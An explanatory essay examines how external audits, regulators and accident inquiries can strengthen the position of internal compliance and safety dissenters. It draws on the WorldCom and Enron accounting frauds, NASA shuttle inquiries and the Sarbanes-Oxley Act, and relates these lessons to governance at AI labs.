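# External audits as a tool of internal compliance and safety staff: lessons from finance, aviation and NASA for AI labs

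## What can outside scrutiny do for someone who objects from inside?

Organisations that handle other people's money or dangerous technology employ compliance and safety staff to make sure the organisation follows the law, a technical standard or a safety limit. These staff include accountants who check a company's books and researchers who test AI models for dangerous capabilities before release. Occasionally, one of them concludes that a decision is wrong and objects. An internal dissenter is an employee or contractor who objects from inside on safety or compliance grounds, whether or not the objection proves right.

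Outside scrutiny is any examination by a body that the organisation's managers do not control, such as an audit firm, a regulator or an accident inquiry. It exists mainly to benefit investors and the public, but it can also help an employee who objects to a decision. A manager who would have dismissed the objection may hesitate if an outsider knows about it or might find out. This gives the dissenter leverage, meaning a greater ability to change the decision. The internal auditors who uncovered the accounting fraud at the telecommunications company WorldCom in 2002 had some leverage, while the engineers who argued against launching the space shuttle Challenger the night before its launch in 1986 had very little.

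Dissenters need leverage because they have knowledge but not authority. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body of AI developers, describes internal teams as knowing their own systems deeply and outside assessors as bringing independent methods and a fresh view. But internal teams also answer to the people they may have to contradict.

*Internal auditors face intense political pressures to influence findings*, from the Wisconsin School of Business, reports that nearly 55% of North American heads of internal audit recalled being told at least once to omit or change an important finding, and 49% recalled being told to keep out of a high-risk area. The Journal of Accountancy reported that the 2015 survey had 494 respondents. In a worldwide survey of more than 14,500 audit professionals, reported by CFO, 23% had been ordered to suppress or significantly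 modify a finding they believed valid, and another 11% preferred not to answer. Heads of department probably face this pressure more than their juniors do, which may explain part of the difference between the two surveys. Both surveys count people who remember such an order, so neither gives a rate per audit. King (2022), in *Internal auditors ‘bullied into silence’*, reported that 14% of internal auditors in a conference survey had suffered some sanction for an unfavourable report, ranging from bullying by colleagues to dismissal.

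### Who controls the overseers

Internal audit is a unit of employees that checks the organisation's own controls and reports to management, the board or both. Its great advantage is access. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes a function designed to have unrestricted access to internal information, which allows deeper and more continuous checking than most outsiders can manage. Its weakness is a double reporting line. *Internal Audit Function* (Morrison, 2026) summarises answers from 373 audit heads to the Institute of Internal Auditors' *2026 North American Pulse of Internal Audit* (2026). Most report their findings to the board, but their administrative reporting lines vary widely. The Institute of Internal Auditors' *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024) acknowledge that the administrative superior is often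 a manager. A finance director in that role cannot remove the head of audit without the board, but can still influence the head of audit's pay.

In an external audit, an outside firm or body examines an organization against a stated standard and reports its conclusion. In companies listed on US exchanges, the audit committee stands between the auditor and management. This group of directors oversees financial reporting and both internal and external audits. Under the U.S. Code, its members may not accept consulting or other fees from the company beyond their pay as directors, and they must give employees a confidential, anonymous way to raise concerns about the accounts.

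A regulator is a public authority that can make binding rules, inspect, and withhold permission or impose penalties. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, is one. American regulators have recently become easier for a President to dismiss. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) describes the Supreme Court's ruling of June 29, 2026 that Congress may not protect members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) from removal at will. Similar protections at dozens of other agencies are now in doubt, although the Court upheld those of the Federal Reserve's governors the same day.

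Advisory panels can recommend action but cannot order it. NASA's *Charter of the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel* describes a panel that reports to both the Administrator, who heads the agency, and Congress. Accident inquiries investigate disasters to establish their causes. Some are run by temporary bodies, such as the commission set up by presidential order after the Challenger disaster (Reagan Library, 1986). The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is permanent. The U.S. Code sets out its structure in *General organization* and separately gives it the power to subpoena witnesses and evidence.

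| Body | Who appoints | Who pays | Who can dismiss | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head of internal audit | Board, with management's input | The company; the board has only a say in the amount | Board, with management's input | Institute of Internal Auditors |
| External auditor of a listed company | Audit committee | The company, at a fee the committee sets | Audit committee, through its control of the appointment | U.S. Code |
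| Audit committee | Board, from its independent members | The company, in directors' fees only | Board, or shareholders at an election | U.S. Code |
| Federal regulator (FTC) | President, with the Senate's consent | Mainly Congress | President, at will since June 2026 | Congressional Research Service |
| NASA's safety advisory panel | NASA's Administrator | NASA | The Administrator can end the charter early, though a statute requires a panel | NASA |
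| Challenger commission | President | NASA supplied funds and staff; members unpaid | President; it expired 60 days after its final report | Reagan Library |
| NTSB | President, with the Senate's consent | Congress | President, for cause only as the statute stands | U.S. Code |

Most of these bodies are independent of any particular manager but depend on someone higher up. A shuttle programme manager has no control over NASA's panel, but the Administrator has a good deal, since the Administrator picks its members and may take up to four of the nine from NASA's own staff. The NTSB is independent of the airlines but less so of the White House, which dismissed board member Todd Inman in March 2026, more than a year before Inman's term was due to end. The White House alleged misconduct, which Inman denied (Fortune, 2026). The useful test for a dissenter is therefore whether the person who overrode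 the objection has any control over the body that might review it.

A board can also gain independence after it is appointed. When NASA appointed the board that investigated the loss of the shuttle Columbia in February 2003, the members thought their charter did too little to secure their independence from the agency. Within 16 days they obtained a new one that gave them their own staff, records and budget and let the chairman appoint more members, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003). NASA's Administrator cooperated fully, and the members would otherwise have had to fight for each of these changes. The White House had anticipated the problem in 1986, when its spokesman, Larry Speakes, asked reporters to think what questions they would raise if NASA had appointed the only board to investigate the Challenger accident, according to the Los Angeles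 Times' *Reagan Names 12 for Shuttle Probe*.

### How outsiders help, and how they do harm

An outsider can get information past a manager who is withholding it, and US securities law sets out how external auditors must do this. An auditor who learns of a likely illegal act must tell management and make sure the audit committee knows too, unless the act is clearly inconsequential. The auditor must also report to the full board if the act materially affects the accounts, nobody corrects it, and that failure is serious enough to justify an unfavourable audit report or a resignation. The board then has one business day to notify the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the markets regulator. If the auditor does not receive a copy of that notice in time, it must send the SEC its own report within another business day, even if it resigns.

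Under the same chain, a company that ignores the warning risks losing its auditor and hearing from its regulator. A regulator with licensing powers can go further and stop the product. An advisory panel has much less leverage, since its reports can at most embarrass an agency or prompt Congress to act.

Protecting the person who spoke is harder, because outsiders seldom control anyone's career. The Columbia board reasoned that people who know of mistakes or negligence often fear dismissal or prosecution, so it took witness statements in confidence and restricted them to its 13 members and a few authorised staff. It accepted that it would have to redact some of the testimony before publication. Confidentiality mainly helps witnesses whose views are still private, so it does little for an engineer who has already objected in a meeting.

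Outsiders can also make an organisation gather evidence it would not otherwise have looked at. This helps a dissenter who has a suspicion but no budget to test it, since few employees can insist on a satisfactory answer themselves. The Columbia board sent NASA more than 600 written requests for information or action. Each had a priority and the signature of a board member, who either approved the answer as satisfactory or sent the request back.

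Outside scrutiny can also leave a dissenter worse off. Management can cite a clean report against the dissenter, who then has to dispute the outside firm's judgement as well as the manager's. The report has this effect even if the auditor never examined the disputed matter, because few people who cite an audit have read its terms.

Those terms often leave the objection out. By statute, financial auditors must search only for illegal acts that have a direct and material effect on the figures in the accounts, so a dangerous breach of a safety rule can fall outside the search if it involves little money. NASA's panel reviews the safety studies and plans "referred to it", though its charter also lets it advise on hazards more broadly. At AI developers, Gomez and colleagues found outside assurance largely confined to narrow technical questions, with little evidence that it covers governance or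 compliance with a company's own safety framework. Even a well-run test of whether a model can help with a cyberattack would not support a researcher who complains that managers skipped a required review. The survey answers about high-risk areas suggest that managers sometimes narrow the scope deliberately, and the Institute of Internal Auditors lists such attempts among the threats to an audit unit's independence.

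The outsider may also pass the complaint back to the manager concerned, even when acting in good faith. Auditors normally test an allegation by asking management about it, and the statutory chain begins with a report to management. If only one employee knew the detail, the auditor's query identifies that employee, and retaliation can follow through dismissal, demotion, transfer, or exclusion from the work.

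### When a manager overrides a warning: an illustration

A simple model shows how these effects combine. The numbers are made up and serve only as an illustration. A manager has received a warning and must either delay a project, at cost D, or go ahead. Let q be the chance that someone able to impose a consequence hears of the warning in time, and L the loss that this person would impose. The manager overrides the warning when

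D > q × L

and gives way once q passes D/L. With D at $10 million and L at $200 million, that threshold is 5%. The outsider need not be at all likely to find out, provided the loss is heavy. Now suppose that a clean audit would serve as a defence and cut L to $80 million. The threshold rises to 12.5%. At a 10% chance of discovery, the manager would have given way without the audit (an expected loss of $20 million against a delay of $10 million) and overrides the warning with it ($8 million against $10 million).

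An external audit raises q when it carries information upward or produces fresh evidence, since a suspicion backed by data is more likely to persuade someone with power. Penalties raise L. A narrow audit scope pushes q towards zero for everything outside it, and even a very large L then has no effect.

Raising L also makes hiding the warning more valuable to the manager. With L at $200 million and q at 10%, as before, the manager does best to accept the $10 million delay. But if the manager can cut q to 4% by keeping the dissenter out of meetings with the auditor, overriding the dissenter has an expected cost of $8 million, which is $2 million less than the delay. Heavier penalties therefore help dissenters most where managers cannot control who talks to the auditor.

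The model overstates the value of outside scrutiny by treating L as the manager's own loss. A fine may fall on the company years later, after the manager has been credited for finishing on time. The model also has no term for whether the warning is correct. A mistaken dissenter with good leverage can impose a $10 million delay as easily as one who is right, unless the outsider is competent enough to tell them apart.

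### Speaking, staying silent or leaving

All this assumes that somebody speaks up. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two responses to an organisation that is going wrong: trying to change it from within (voice) and leaving (exit). An employee can also stay and say nothing. Someone choosing among these will weigh how likely speaking up is to change the decision, and how much that change matters to them, against how likely and how harmful retaliation would be.

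The dissenter's choice and the manager's affect each other. When q is far below the manager's threshold, an objection exposes the dissenter and changes nothing, so most people will sensibly keep quiet, which keeps q low. A credible outside channel can break this cycle by making objections more likely to have an effect or safer to raise.

The effect of exit is more ambiguous. Hirschman argued that a believable threat to leave can strengthen voice, but that the people who care most about quality, and would have complained loudest, tend to leave first. A safety engineer who resigns may be freer to talk to a regulator if no confidentiality agreement forbids it, but loses access to new documents and any say in the next decision. An auditor who arrives a year later will mostly interview people who did not object.

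## Why did WorldCom's internal auditors succeed when Enron's critics did not?

WorldCom was the second-largest telecommunications company in the United States when its accounting fraud became public in June 2002. It had grown by buying other companies, often with its own shares, and so depended on a rising share price. In July 2000 it gave up its biggest planned purchase, the rival carrier Sprint, after antitrust officials objected. Bernard Ebbers, the chief executive, kept promising double-digit growth, and Scott Sullivan, the chief financial officer, directed accounting entries that made the company appear to achieve it. In *Report of Investigation*, Beresford, Katzenbach and Rogers (2003), who joined the board after the fraud became public, counted more than $9 billion in false or unsupported entries from 1999 to early 2002. They could not interview Ebbers, Sullivan or anyone from the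 external auditor, Arthur Andersen, so they had to infer much of what those people knew from documents and interviews with some 122 current and former employees.

### How a running cost became an asset

Most of the false entries concerned line costs, which are what a telephone company pays to carry calls and data. They made up about half of WorldCom's expenses, and investors followed the ratio of line costs to revenue. In 1999 and 2000 senior finance managers kept that ratio down by releasing about $3.3 billion from reserves, mostly money set aside for expected bills. By the end of 2000 the reserves were nearly gone, and WorldCom had signed long leases for network capacity that its customers were not using. Sullivan told managers to bring the ratio back to 41%, but on April 17, 2001 they reported that they still could not find the savings. Nine days later WorldCom announced a ratio of 42%,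 largely because it had recorded $544 million of line costs as capital spending.

An ordinary running cost counts against profit in the quarter when it arises. Money spent on a lasting asset, such as a cable, goes onto the balance sheet, and the company charges it against profit bit by bit over the asset's life, as depreciation. If a company wrongly treats a running cost C as an asset, and charges depreciation d on it in the same quarter, its reported profit before tax rises by

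C − d

In the second quarter of 2001 C was $560 million, and d was zero because WorldCom did not start depreciating these amounts until late August. A loss became a profit:

−$401 million + $560 million = $159 million

The expense still reduces profit later. If WorldCom had spread the $560 million over ten years, for example, its profit would have been $14 million lower in each following quarter, making each new target a little harder to reach honestly. Sullivan apparently planned to write off the inflated assets in one large restructuring charge in 2002.

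Beresford and colleagues give these amounts, in millions of dollars:

| Quarter | Line costs recorded as capital spending | Capital spending reported to the board | Actual capital spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2001 | 544 | 2,235 | 1,691 |
| Q2 2001 | 560 | 2,033 | 1,473 |
| Q3 2001 | 743 | 1,786 | 1,044 |
| Q4 2001 | 841 | 1,785 | 944 |
| Q1 2002 | 818 | about 1,250 | 462 |

The figures in the last quarter's row do not sum exactly because the board saw that quarter's spending only as a bar on a chart. By then, well over half of the capital spending that directors saw was really line costs.

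The controller, David Myers, and the director of general accounting, Buford Yates, had rejected the idea when a manager in their department proposed it in July 2000, because they could find no accounting rule that allowed it. When the entries later began, staff made them without supporting documents. For the third quarter of 2001, Myers passed the amount along on a Post-it note.

### What internal audit could examine

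People in three accounting groups knew about the entries, and several eventually refused to make them. One manager who went along feared that losing his job would endanger his immigration status. Nobody took the matter to internal audit, Andersen or the board. Staff in the group that tracked company property later said they had nowhere to complain, because their superiors were requesting or making the entries and internal audit reported to Sullivan.

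Cynthia Cooper ran WorldCom's internal audit department, which she had started in 1994. According to Time's *Cynthia Cooper*, the executives she worked under then had little interest in financial checking, but she won Ebbers over with a presentation on how much wasted money her staff could find. The department then spent its time on operational audits, which look for inefficiency, and until 2002 it generally left auditing the accounts to Andersen.

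The department was also understaffed. Thornburgh (2002), in *First Interim Report of Dick Thornburgh, Bankruptcy Court Examiner*, reports that it had 27 staff, about half as many as comparable departments, and cost $87,000 per auditor against a peer average of $161,000. The audit committee could have balanced Sullivan's influence over the department, but it met for only three to five hours a year, and Thornburgh found that it played no effective part in choosing what to audit. However, management could not dismiss Cooper without the committee's agreement.

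Because of these limits, Cooper's team missed the fraud in late 2001 even though it had evidence of it. The team was auditing capital spending, and Sullivan had told Myers that he did not want the audit to be comprehensive. In December the team received a chart of nine months' capital spending that listed $2.3 billion, about a third of the company's total, under "Corporate". Glyn Smith, an audit manager, asked what the money had been spent on. Beresford and colleagues could not establish what answer he received, if any. The final audit report gave the figure as $174 million, and a footnote explained that this excluded line costs, among other things. The chart was only background to an audit of operations, and one employee said the department also wanted to avoid digging in Sullivan's "backyard".

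### Why Andersen missed the fraud

Andersen had audited WorldCom for more than a decade. It identified the main risks, checked that the company had procedures to manage them, and tested relatively few of the figures. This can work where the procedures are sound, but WorldCom's accountants could enter $560 million without supporting documents. Andersen tested capital spending by sampling authorised projects, and the false assets had no authorisation, so they could not appear in the sample. It also used software to look for unusual changes from one quarter to the next, but the accountants made the false entries to keep the ratio steady. In June 2001 the audit team met to consider how managers might falsify the accounts. The team named improper capitalisation as a significant risk, judged it unlikely, and did not change the audit plan.

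WorldCom's managers hid information from Andersen and gave it altered revenue reports. In August 2001, shortly before Andersen was due to test one group of accounts, an accounting director moved the first quarter's $544 million out of them and split it into ten assets of $54.4 million each. Myers refused Andersen's repeated requests to see the computerised general ledger, the master record of the company's entries. When Robert Pierson, a director on the operations side, searched that ledger in May 2002, he found the false entries within about ten minutes.

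An auditor can go to the audit committee when a client refuses it access to the ledger, but Andersen apparently never did. It also didn't tell the committee that it rated WorldCom a "maximum risk" client, and its 2001 report marked the company's controls as effective throughout. From 1999 to 2001 WorldCom paid Andersen $7.8 million for the main audit, $6.6 million for audits that other countries required, and about $50 million for consulting, tax work and litigation support, much of which the Sarbanes-Oxley Act later restricted. Andersen described itself to the committee as a member of WorldCom's team. Beresford and colleagues found no evidence that Andersen knew of the capitalised line costs. The fees gave it a motive to avoid a confrontation over the ledger, though they do not prove that it went easy on WorldCom.

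Andersen's handling of a complaint in October 2000 left the dissenter worse off than if Andersen had never heard it. WorldCom employees in Britain told Andersen's London audit team that American managers had ordered the release of $33.6 million in reserves without support. The London team told its American colleagues, who asked WorldCom's senior managers about it and seem to have accepted their answer. Myers reprimanded the employee who had spoken to the auditors and told him never to do it again.

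Cooper had a similar experience in early 2002, when her department audited WorldCom's wireless business. The business's reserve for customers who would not pay their bills was far too small. General Accounting had taken $65 million out of it for the last quarter of 2001, and the balance had fallen below zero, as if the business could collect more than it had billed. Cooper raised this with Ken Avery of Andersen before the audit committee's March meeting and again afterwards. Both times he assured her that reserves were adequate for the company as a whole. She obtained Andersen's working papers and saw no test that supported his answer.

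Sullivan spoke to Andersen too, and on March 26 he complained to Cooper that she had approached the auditor without first talking to Myers. Two or three days later he shouted at her over the phone for continuing to ask about the reserve. Max Bobbitt, who chaired the audit committee, supported internal audit in its conflicts with Sullivan that year. But Andersen, the company's auditor, disagreed with Cooper about the accounting.

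### May and June 2002

Federal prosecutors indicted Andersen in March 2002 for destroying documents about another client, the energy company Enron, and WorldCom's audit committee recommended replacing the firm. KPMG took over on May 14. When it announced the change, WorldCom (2002) denied any disagreement with Andersen over accounting or the scope of the audit, and quoted Sullivan praising the old firm.

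Cooper's department had planned to audit capital spending again late in 2002 or in 2003. Near the end of May it brought the work forward and widened it to cover some of the accounting. Witnesses gave Beresford and colleagues conflicting reasons for this. On May 21 an accounting director, Mark Abide, had sent the department a newspaper article about a former employee's complaints, but Cooper denied that its allegations were what prompted the change. Questions left over from 2001, the SEC's inquiry and Sullivan's outburst may each have contributed.

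On May 29 Sanjeev Sethi, a finance director, explained part of a gap between two spending reports as "prepaid capacity", which came to about $800 million a quarter. The auditors had apparently never heard the term. Sethi and Abide both knew more than they told the auditors, and both suggested asking Myers. The magazine CFO reported that Cooper first looked for proof and had Gene Morse, a colleague who was good with computers, trace the amounts between accounts. Morse got into the journal system and soon found the first entry, because it was very large and in round dollars.

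Myers emailed Cooper on June 4 and 5 to question whether the audit was worth doing. On June 11, according to WorldCom's later statement to the SEC, Sullivan asked Cooper to wait until the third quarter and then to audit only the second quarter's figures. He was planning to write off the false assets in the second quarter, so if Cooper had agreed, she might have found the evidence mixed into a much larger restructuring charge. Sullivan also told Cooper that the transfers had begun in the third quarter of 2001, two quarters later than they really had.

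Cooper carried on, and around June 12 she and Smith told Bobbitt about entries of $743 million, $941 million and $818 million, a total of about $2.5 billion over three quarters. An accountant had since reduced the $941 million entry by $100 million. At Bobbitt's request, they also discussed the entries that day with Farrell Malone, who led KPMG's audit of WorldCom. Bobbitt and Malone encouraged Cooper to continue, but wanted more information before taking the matter to the full committee.

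On June 17 Cooper and Smith went from office to office asking for the documents behind the entries. Betty Vinson, who had made some of the entries, sent the two auditors to Yates or Myers, and Yates sent them to Myers. Myers admitted that he had no support for the entries and said he would not invent any. He told Malone the same the next day and added that Andersen had not known. On June 19 Sullivan tried to persuade Malone that the spare capacity would earn revenue later and that the company could match the cost to that revenue. During the meeting he asked Myers to look for other costs that the company could have capitalised. Myers said afterwards that he would have to create the documents, and Malone replied that he had no interest in fabricated support.

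On the morning of June 20, Sullivan asked Bobbitt to wait until the end of the week to tell the audit committee. Bobbitt refused, and the committee met that day. WorldCom's statement to the SEC lists Sullivan and Myers among those present, along with Cooper and Smith, the internal auditors who had exposed them. Malone told the committee that the transfers broke accounting rules. Some directors without accounting training found Sullivan's explanation reasonable, and some suspected that KPMG did not understand the industry. The committee gave Sullivan until Monday, June 24, to justify himself in writing. He produced two pages with no figures to support the amounts. Andersen then telephoned to withdraw its opinion on the 2001 accounts. On June 25 the board dismissed Sullivan and accepted Myers's resignation, and WorldCom (2002) announced that it would restate $3.055 billion for 2001 and $797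 million for the first quarter of 2002. It credited the discovery to an internal audit.

### Did the new auditor make the difference?

Cooper challenged Sullivan's accounting twice within four months. In March, when Andersen was the external auditor, she got nowhere. By June KPMG had replaced Andersen, and the company dismissed Sullivan within two weeks of her going to Bobbitt. The change of auditor does not fully explain the different result. KPMG was still learning WorldCom's books, and it was Cooper's team that found the fraudulent entries, through the ledger that Myers had withheld from Andersen. The two disputes were also very different. The first was about a reserve for bad debts, which is an estimate, and Andersen could at least pretend that a shortage in one division did not matter. The second was about $818 million of line costs, which nobody could defend once the controller had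 admitted that there was no paperwork for them.

KPMG mattered more after the discovery. WorldCom was paying KPMG as it had paid Andersen, but KPMG's Malone had signed none of the earlier accounts and had no past opinion to protect. His view also gave the directors a reason to disbelieve Sullivan, the finance chief, whom they greatly admired. Without Malone, the committee would have had to choose between Sullivan and Cooper, an internal auditor who reported to Sullivan. Andersen did condemn the accounting on June 24, but by then it had lost the client and had little left to defend, so its answer is weak evidence of what it would have told Cooper while still WorldCom's auditor.

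Another change since the winter was the SEC's request for documents, which WorldCom announced on March 11. Thornburgh's summary of the request lists loans to officers, revenue, goodwill and reserves for unpaid bills, but not line costs, so the inquiry probably did not lead anyone to the entries. It did, however, make hiding the entries riskier for everyone who learned of them.

It is harder to judge how much Ebbers's departure helped Cooper. In April the outside directors met on their own for the first time and pushed him out, so in June Cooper was reporting to a board that had just removed its most powerful executive. But WorldCom also promoted Sullivan when it announced the resignation on April 30, so the man she was challenging had gained rank. Enron's collapse had already made the audit committee more attentive. Its February 2002 meeting lasted nearly two hours instead of the usual one,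 which Beresford and colleagues attribute to the scandal.

Pierson's discovery also suggests that the fraud was becoming hard to hide. His division did most of the company's real capital spending, and Sullivan was telling it to cut its $2.4 billion budget by a further $1 billion while telling investors to expect about $5 billion in capital spending. Pierson prepared a slide showing the gap for the May 23 board meeting, but Sullivan talked the chief operating officer out of using it. Someone might well have demanded an explanation later in the year, though by then the restructuring charge might have hidden the gap.

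The audit committee acted fast by ordinary standards. The public announcement came thirteen days after Cooper approached Bobbitt and five days after the full committee took up the matter. The eight-day wait before the full committee was involved was risky. It allowed Cooper to obtain Myers's admission, but it also left Sullivan and Myers in their jobs and in control of the accounting records. In Time's joint interview, *Cynthia Cooper, Sherron Watkins, Coleen Rowley*, Cooper recalled that she had known she might lose her job and had cleared some things out of her office.

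### Enron

Sherron Watkins, a vice president at Enron who worked for its chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, had less luck. Enron had been hiding losses using partnerships that Fastow ran, and some of these arrangements relied on the value of Enron's own shares, which was falling. On August 15, 2001, the day after the chief executive resigned, Watkins wrote an anonymous letter to the chairman, Kenneth Lay, warning that Enron might collapse in a wave of accounting scandals. She met Lay a week later and gave him a longer memo.

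Watkins asked for an independent review and advised Lay not to give it to Vinson & Elkins, a Houston law firm, because it had worked on some of the transactions. Enron hired the firm anyway. Enron's general counsel, James Derrick, agreed with the firm that its lawyers would make a preliminary inquiry, without examining the transactions in detail or second-guessing Andersen's accounting advice. Watkins's complaint was that the accounting was wrong, so the terms excluded most of what she had asked someone to check. The lawyers interviewed senior people at Enron and two Andersen partners. On October 15 they reported to Derrick that the facts did not call for a wider independent investigation, although they warned of bad publicity and lawsuits. Enron announced a quarterly loss of $618 million the next day and filed for bankruptcy on December 2.

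Watkins had also telephoned a former colleague at Andersen in August, and her concerns reached the partner in charge of the Enron audit, but this did not help her either. The review protected Enron's managers for two months, and meanwhile the company considered dismissing her. Watkins told Time she was shocked to see a detailed memo on the advantages and disadvantages of doing so.

Carl Bass worked in Andersen's Professional Standards Group, which advised the firm's audit teams on difficult accounting questions. He objected to several of Enron's transactions, including some that involved Fastow's partnerships, but the audit team overrode his advice. Enron's managers learned of his objections and complained about him, and in March 2001 Andersen took him off Enron matters. Andersen had earned $52 million from Enron the year before, about half of it for work other than the audit. Bass was outside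 Enron and his technical judgement was good, but the partners who dealt with the client could have him removed.

At both companies, the outsider's usefulness depended on whom it had to satisfy. At Enron, Watkins took her warning to Lay, the chairman, and left the choice of investigator to him. The investigator, Vinson & Elkins, reported to Enron's general counsel, who reported to Lay. At WorldCom, Malone could take his view straight to the audit committee, whose chairman had already heard from Cooper and had just refused Sullivan a delay.

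Watkins's case was also harder to prove than Cooper's. Cooper could point to unsupported accounting entries, while Watkins was questioning complicated structures that Andersen had approved. But that difficulty does not explain why the law firm Vinson & Elkins found so little. The firm had agreed not to examine the transactions in detail or discuss them with accountants. A special committee of Enron's board, chaired by the law school dean William Powers, reported in February 2002 that it had identified the worst problems only by doing both.

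## Did Sarbanes-Oxley give internal critics a stronger position?

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, or *Public Law 107–204* (2002), became law five weeks after WorldCom announced that its accounts were false. Congress wrote it mainly to protect investors, but it also gives employees who think the accounts are wrong a way to reach the board without going through management, and it forbids companies to punish people for reporting fraud.

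### What the Act changed

Section 301 gave audit committees control over the external auditor, including responsibility for settling its disagreements with management, and required a confidential channel for employees' complaints. It also lets the committee hire its own lawyers and other advisers at the company's expense. A company that does not comply can lose its stock exchange listing. At Enron, the general counsel had agreed on narrow terms for the inquiry into Sherron Watkins's warning. A committee with its own advisers could have ordered a full examination of the accounting, though section 301 would not have obliged it to.

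The Act also reduced the income an auditor could lose by agreeing with an internal critic. WorldCom had paid Andersen far more for other work than for its audits. Section 201 bars audit firms from selling their audit clients eight kinds of service, including bookkeeping and the design of financial systems, and lets the audit regulator add more. Auditors may still do tax work if the client's audit committee approves it in advance. The company still pays for the audit, so the auditor still depends on it for income.

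Section 303 forbids officers, directors and people acting under their direction to mislead or coerce the external auditor. *Improper Influence on Conduct of Audits* (2003), the SEC's implementing rule, gives examples such as threatening to cancel the audit because the auditor objects to the accounting, or trying to have an objecting partner removed. Enron's complaints about Carl Bass, the Andersen accountant who opposed some of its transactions, came close to the second example. The rule applies even if the attempt fails, and it covers managers who should have known that the accounts could become misleading. But only the SEC can bring a civil case under section 303, so an employee who sees a manager lie to the auditor can report it but cannot sue.

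Some commenters on the draft rule wanted it to cover lies to internal auditors as well. The SEC declined because it read section 303 as protecting the independent audit. The rule would therefore not have covered Scott Sullivan's false statement to Cynthia Cooper about when WorldCom's transfers began, though it would have covered the same statement to KPMG.

Section 404 concerns internal controls, the procedures meant to catch errors and fraud, such as a rule that nobody may record an asset without an invoice. Management must assess these controls every year, and section 404(b) requires the external auditor to report on that assessment. This gives a junior accountant a stronger basis for objecting. WorldCom's accountants could only argue with their superiors about entries that had no paperwork. Under section 404, they could have pointed to a control that management had publicly vouched for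 and the auditor would test.

Section 302 requires the chief executive and the chief financial officer to personally certify each quarterly and annual report. They must also state that they have told the auditor and the audit committee of any fraud, however small, involving managers or anyone else with a significant role in internal controls. If an accountant sends the chief financial officer written evidence of such a fraud, that officer must either pass it on or sign a false statement.

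### Following one complaint

Suppose a controller at a company with a pre-tax profit of $500 million tells an accountant to record $20 million of repair costs as new equipment. If the accountant objects, the controller can offer a plausible reason or give the entry to someone more willing. Most complaints that go no further than this leave no record.

The accountant then writes anonymously to the audit committee's hotline. Section 301 requires the committee to set up procedures for the "receipt, retention, and treatment" of complaints but lets it decide how they work. The committee may let the company's lawyers or internal auditors sort the messages, and they may mistake this one for a quarrel between colleagues. Because the message is anonymous, an investigator may have no way to ask the accountant for the invoice numbers. The controller may still guess who wrote it.

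If the message gets through, internal audit will probably look into it and report to the committee. The committee will also hear from the finance chief, who knows the business better than the directors do. The directors can hire an outside accountant to settle the matter or accept the finance chief's explanation.

The external auditor may hear of the complaint at this stage. Section 301 does not require the committee to forward it, but US auditing standards require the auditor to ask the committee about tips it has received. The auditor must then decide whether the error is material, meaning large or important enough to affect an investor's judgement. Auditors often start from a threshold of about 5% of pre-tax profit, and the $20 million error is 4%. The SEC warns against relying on the percentage alone, because a deliberate error, or one that hides a missed target, can be material even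 if it is small. An auditor who wants to avoid conflict can still find reasons to treat the error as immaterial.

If the company corrects the entry, the audit report will probably not mention it. Nobody outside the company will know that the accountant's objection succeeded, and the accountant may not know either. If the company refuses and the error is material, the auditor should qualify its opinion or state that the accounts are wrong.

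At nearly every stage, someone can legally end the matter by deciding the explanation is good enough. The accountant can avoid most of these people by going straight to the SEC, but the agency has to choose among many tips and may take years to act.

### Pressure on internal auditors

Internal audit is a weak point in this chain because a manager may control its budget and its head's prospects. The 2015 survey of North American audit heads asked about misuse of the audit unit, as well as the orders to change findings or avoid risky areas. Accounting Today's *Corporate Pressure Threatens Objectivity of Internal Auditors* reports that 31.5% recalled being told to work in low-risk areas so that an executive could investigate or retaliate against someone else. An employee who complains to internal audit may therefore be complaining to a unit that managers have already used against a colleague.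 The pressure on audit heads ranged from cuts in staff and budgets to threats of dismissal and even violence.

Patricia Miller, who co-wrote the study, defines political pressure as including attempts to protect the organisation as well as to gain a personal benefit. Some of the managers behind these orders may therefore have believed they were serving the company, which would make them harder to deter with the threat of a fraud charge.

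These answers date from more than a decade after the Act, and some internal auditors still reported sanctions for unfavourable findings in 2022, so the Act clearly did not end the pressure. Without a comparable survey from before 2002, it is unknown whether the Act reduced it. One reason to doubt that it did much is that section 301 gives the audit committee control over the external auditor but does not mention the head of internal audit.

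### Protection from retaliation

Section 806 forbids a listed company from dismissing, demoting, threatening or harassing an employee for reporting what the employee reasonably believes to be securities fraud, certain other federal frauds or a breach of SEC rules, even if that belief is mistaken. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), part of the Labor Department, first examines claims of retaliation. The section's current text, in OSHA's *Sarbanes Oxley Act (SOX)*, protects reports to a federal agency, to Congress, to a supervisor, or to anyone else working for the employer who has authority to investigate.

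Section 806 does not name the external auditor, so an employee who goes to the audit firm alone has less certain protection than one who goes to a manager. It also omits the press. In *Tides v. Boeing* (2011), a federal appeals court ruled against two internal auditors whom Boeing had fired for talking to a newspaper about its financial controls. Most safety concerns also fall outside the section. An engineer who reports a dangerous product has no claim unless they also reasonably believe that someone is committing one of the listed frauds or breaking an SEC rule.

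An employee who wins can get the job back, with back pay, interest and legal costs. The employee must file the claim with the Labor Department within 180 days, twice the limit Congress set in 2002. If the department has not decided within another 180 days, the employee can take the case to a federal court and ask for a jury. In *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), the Supreme Court extended the protection to employees of private contractors that serve listed companies. An accountant in Bass's position could now bring a claim against the audit firm.

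Supporters expected a great deal of section 806, which seemed to offer the broadest protection then available to private-sector whistleblowers, as law professor Moberly recalls in *Sarbanes-Oxley's Whistleblower Provisions*. For the earlier *Unfulfilled Expectations*, Moberly analyzed more than 700 Labor Department decisions from the Act's first three years. OSHA had found for the employee in 13 of 361 cases, or 3.6%. Administrative law judges, who hear appeals from OSHA, found for 6.5% of employees. That amounted to six people, and the department's review board overturned three of those decisions, according to Accounting Today's *SOX whistleblowers open to retaliation*. The board itself had never ruled for a whistleblower.

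The success rate of claims did not improve quickly. The Center for Public Integrity (2010) counted 25 claims upheld and 1,066 dismissed by June 2010, so a little over 2% succeeded.

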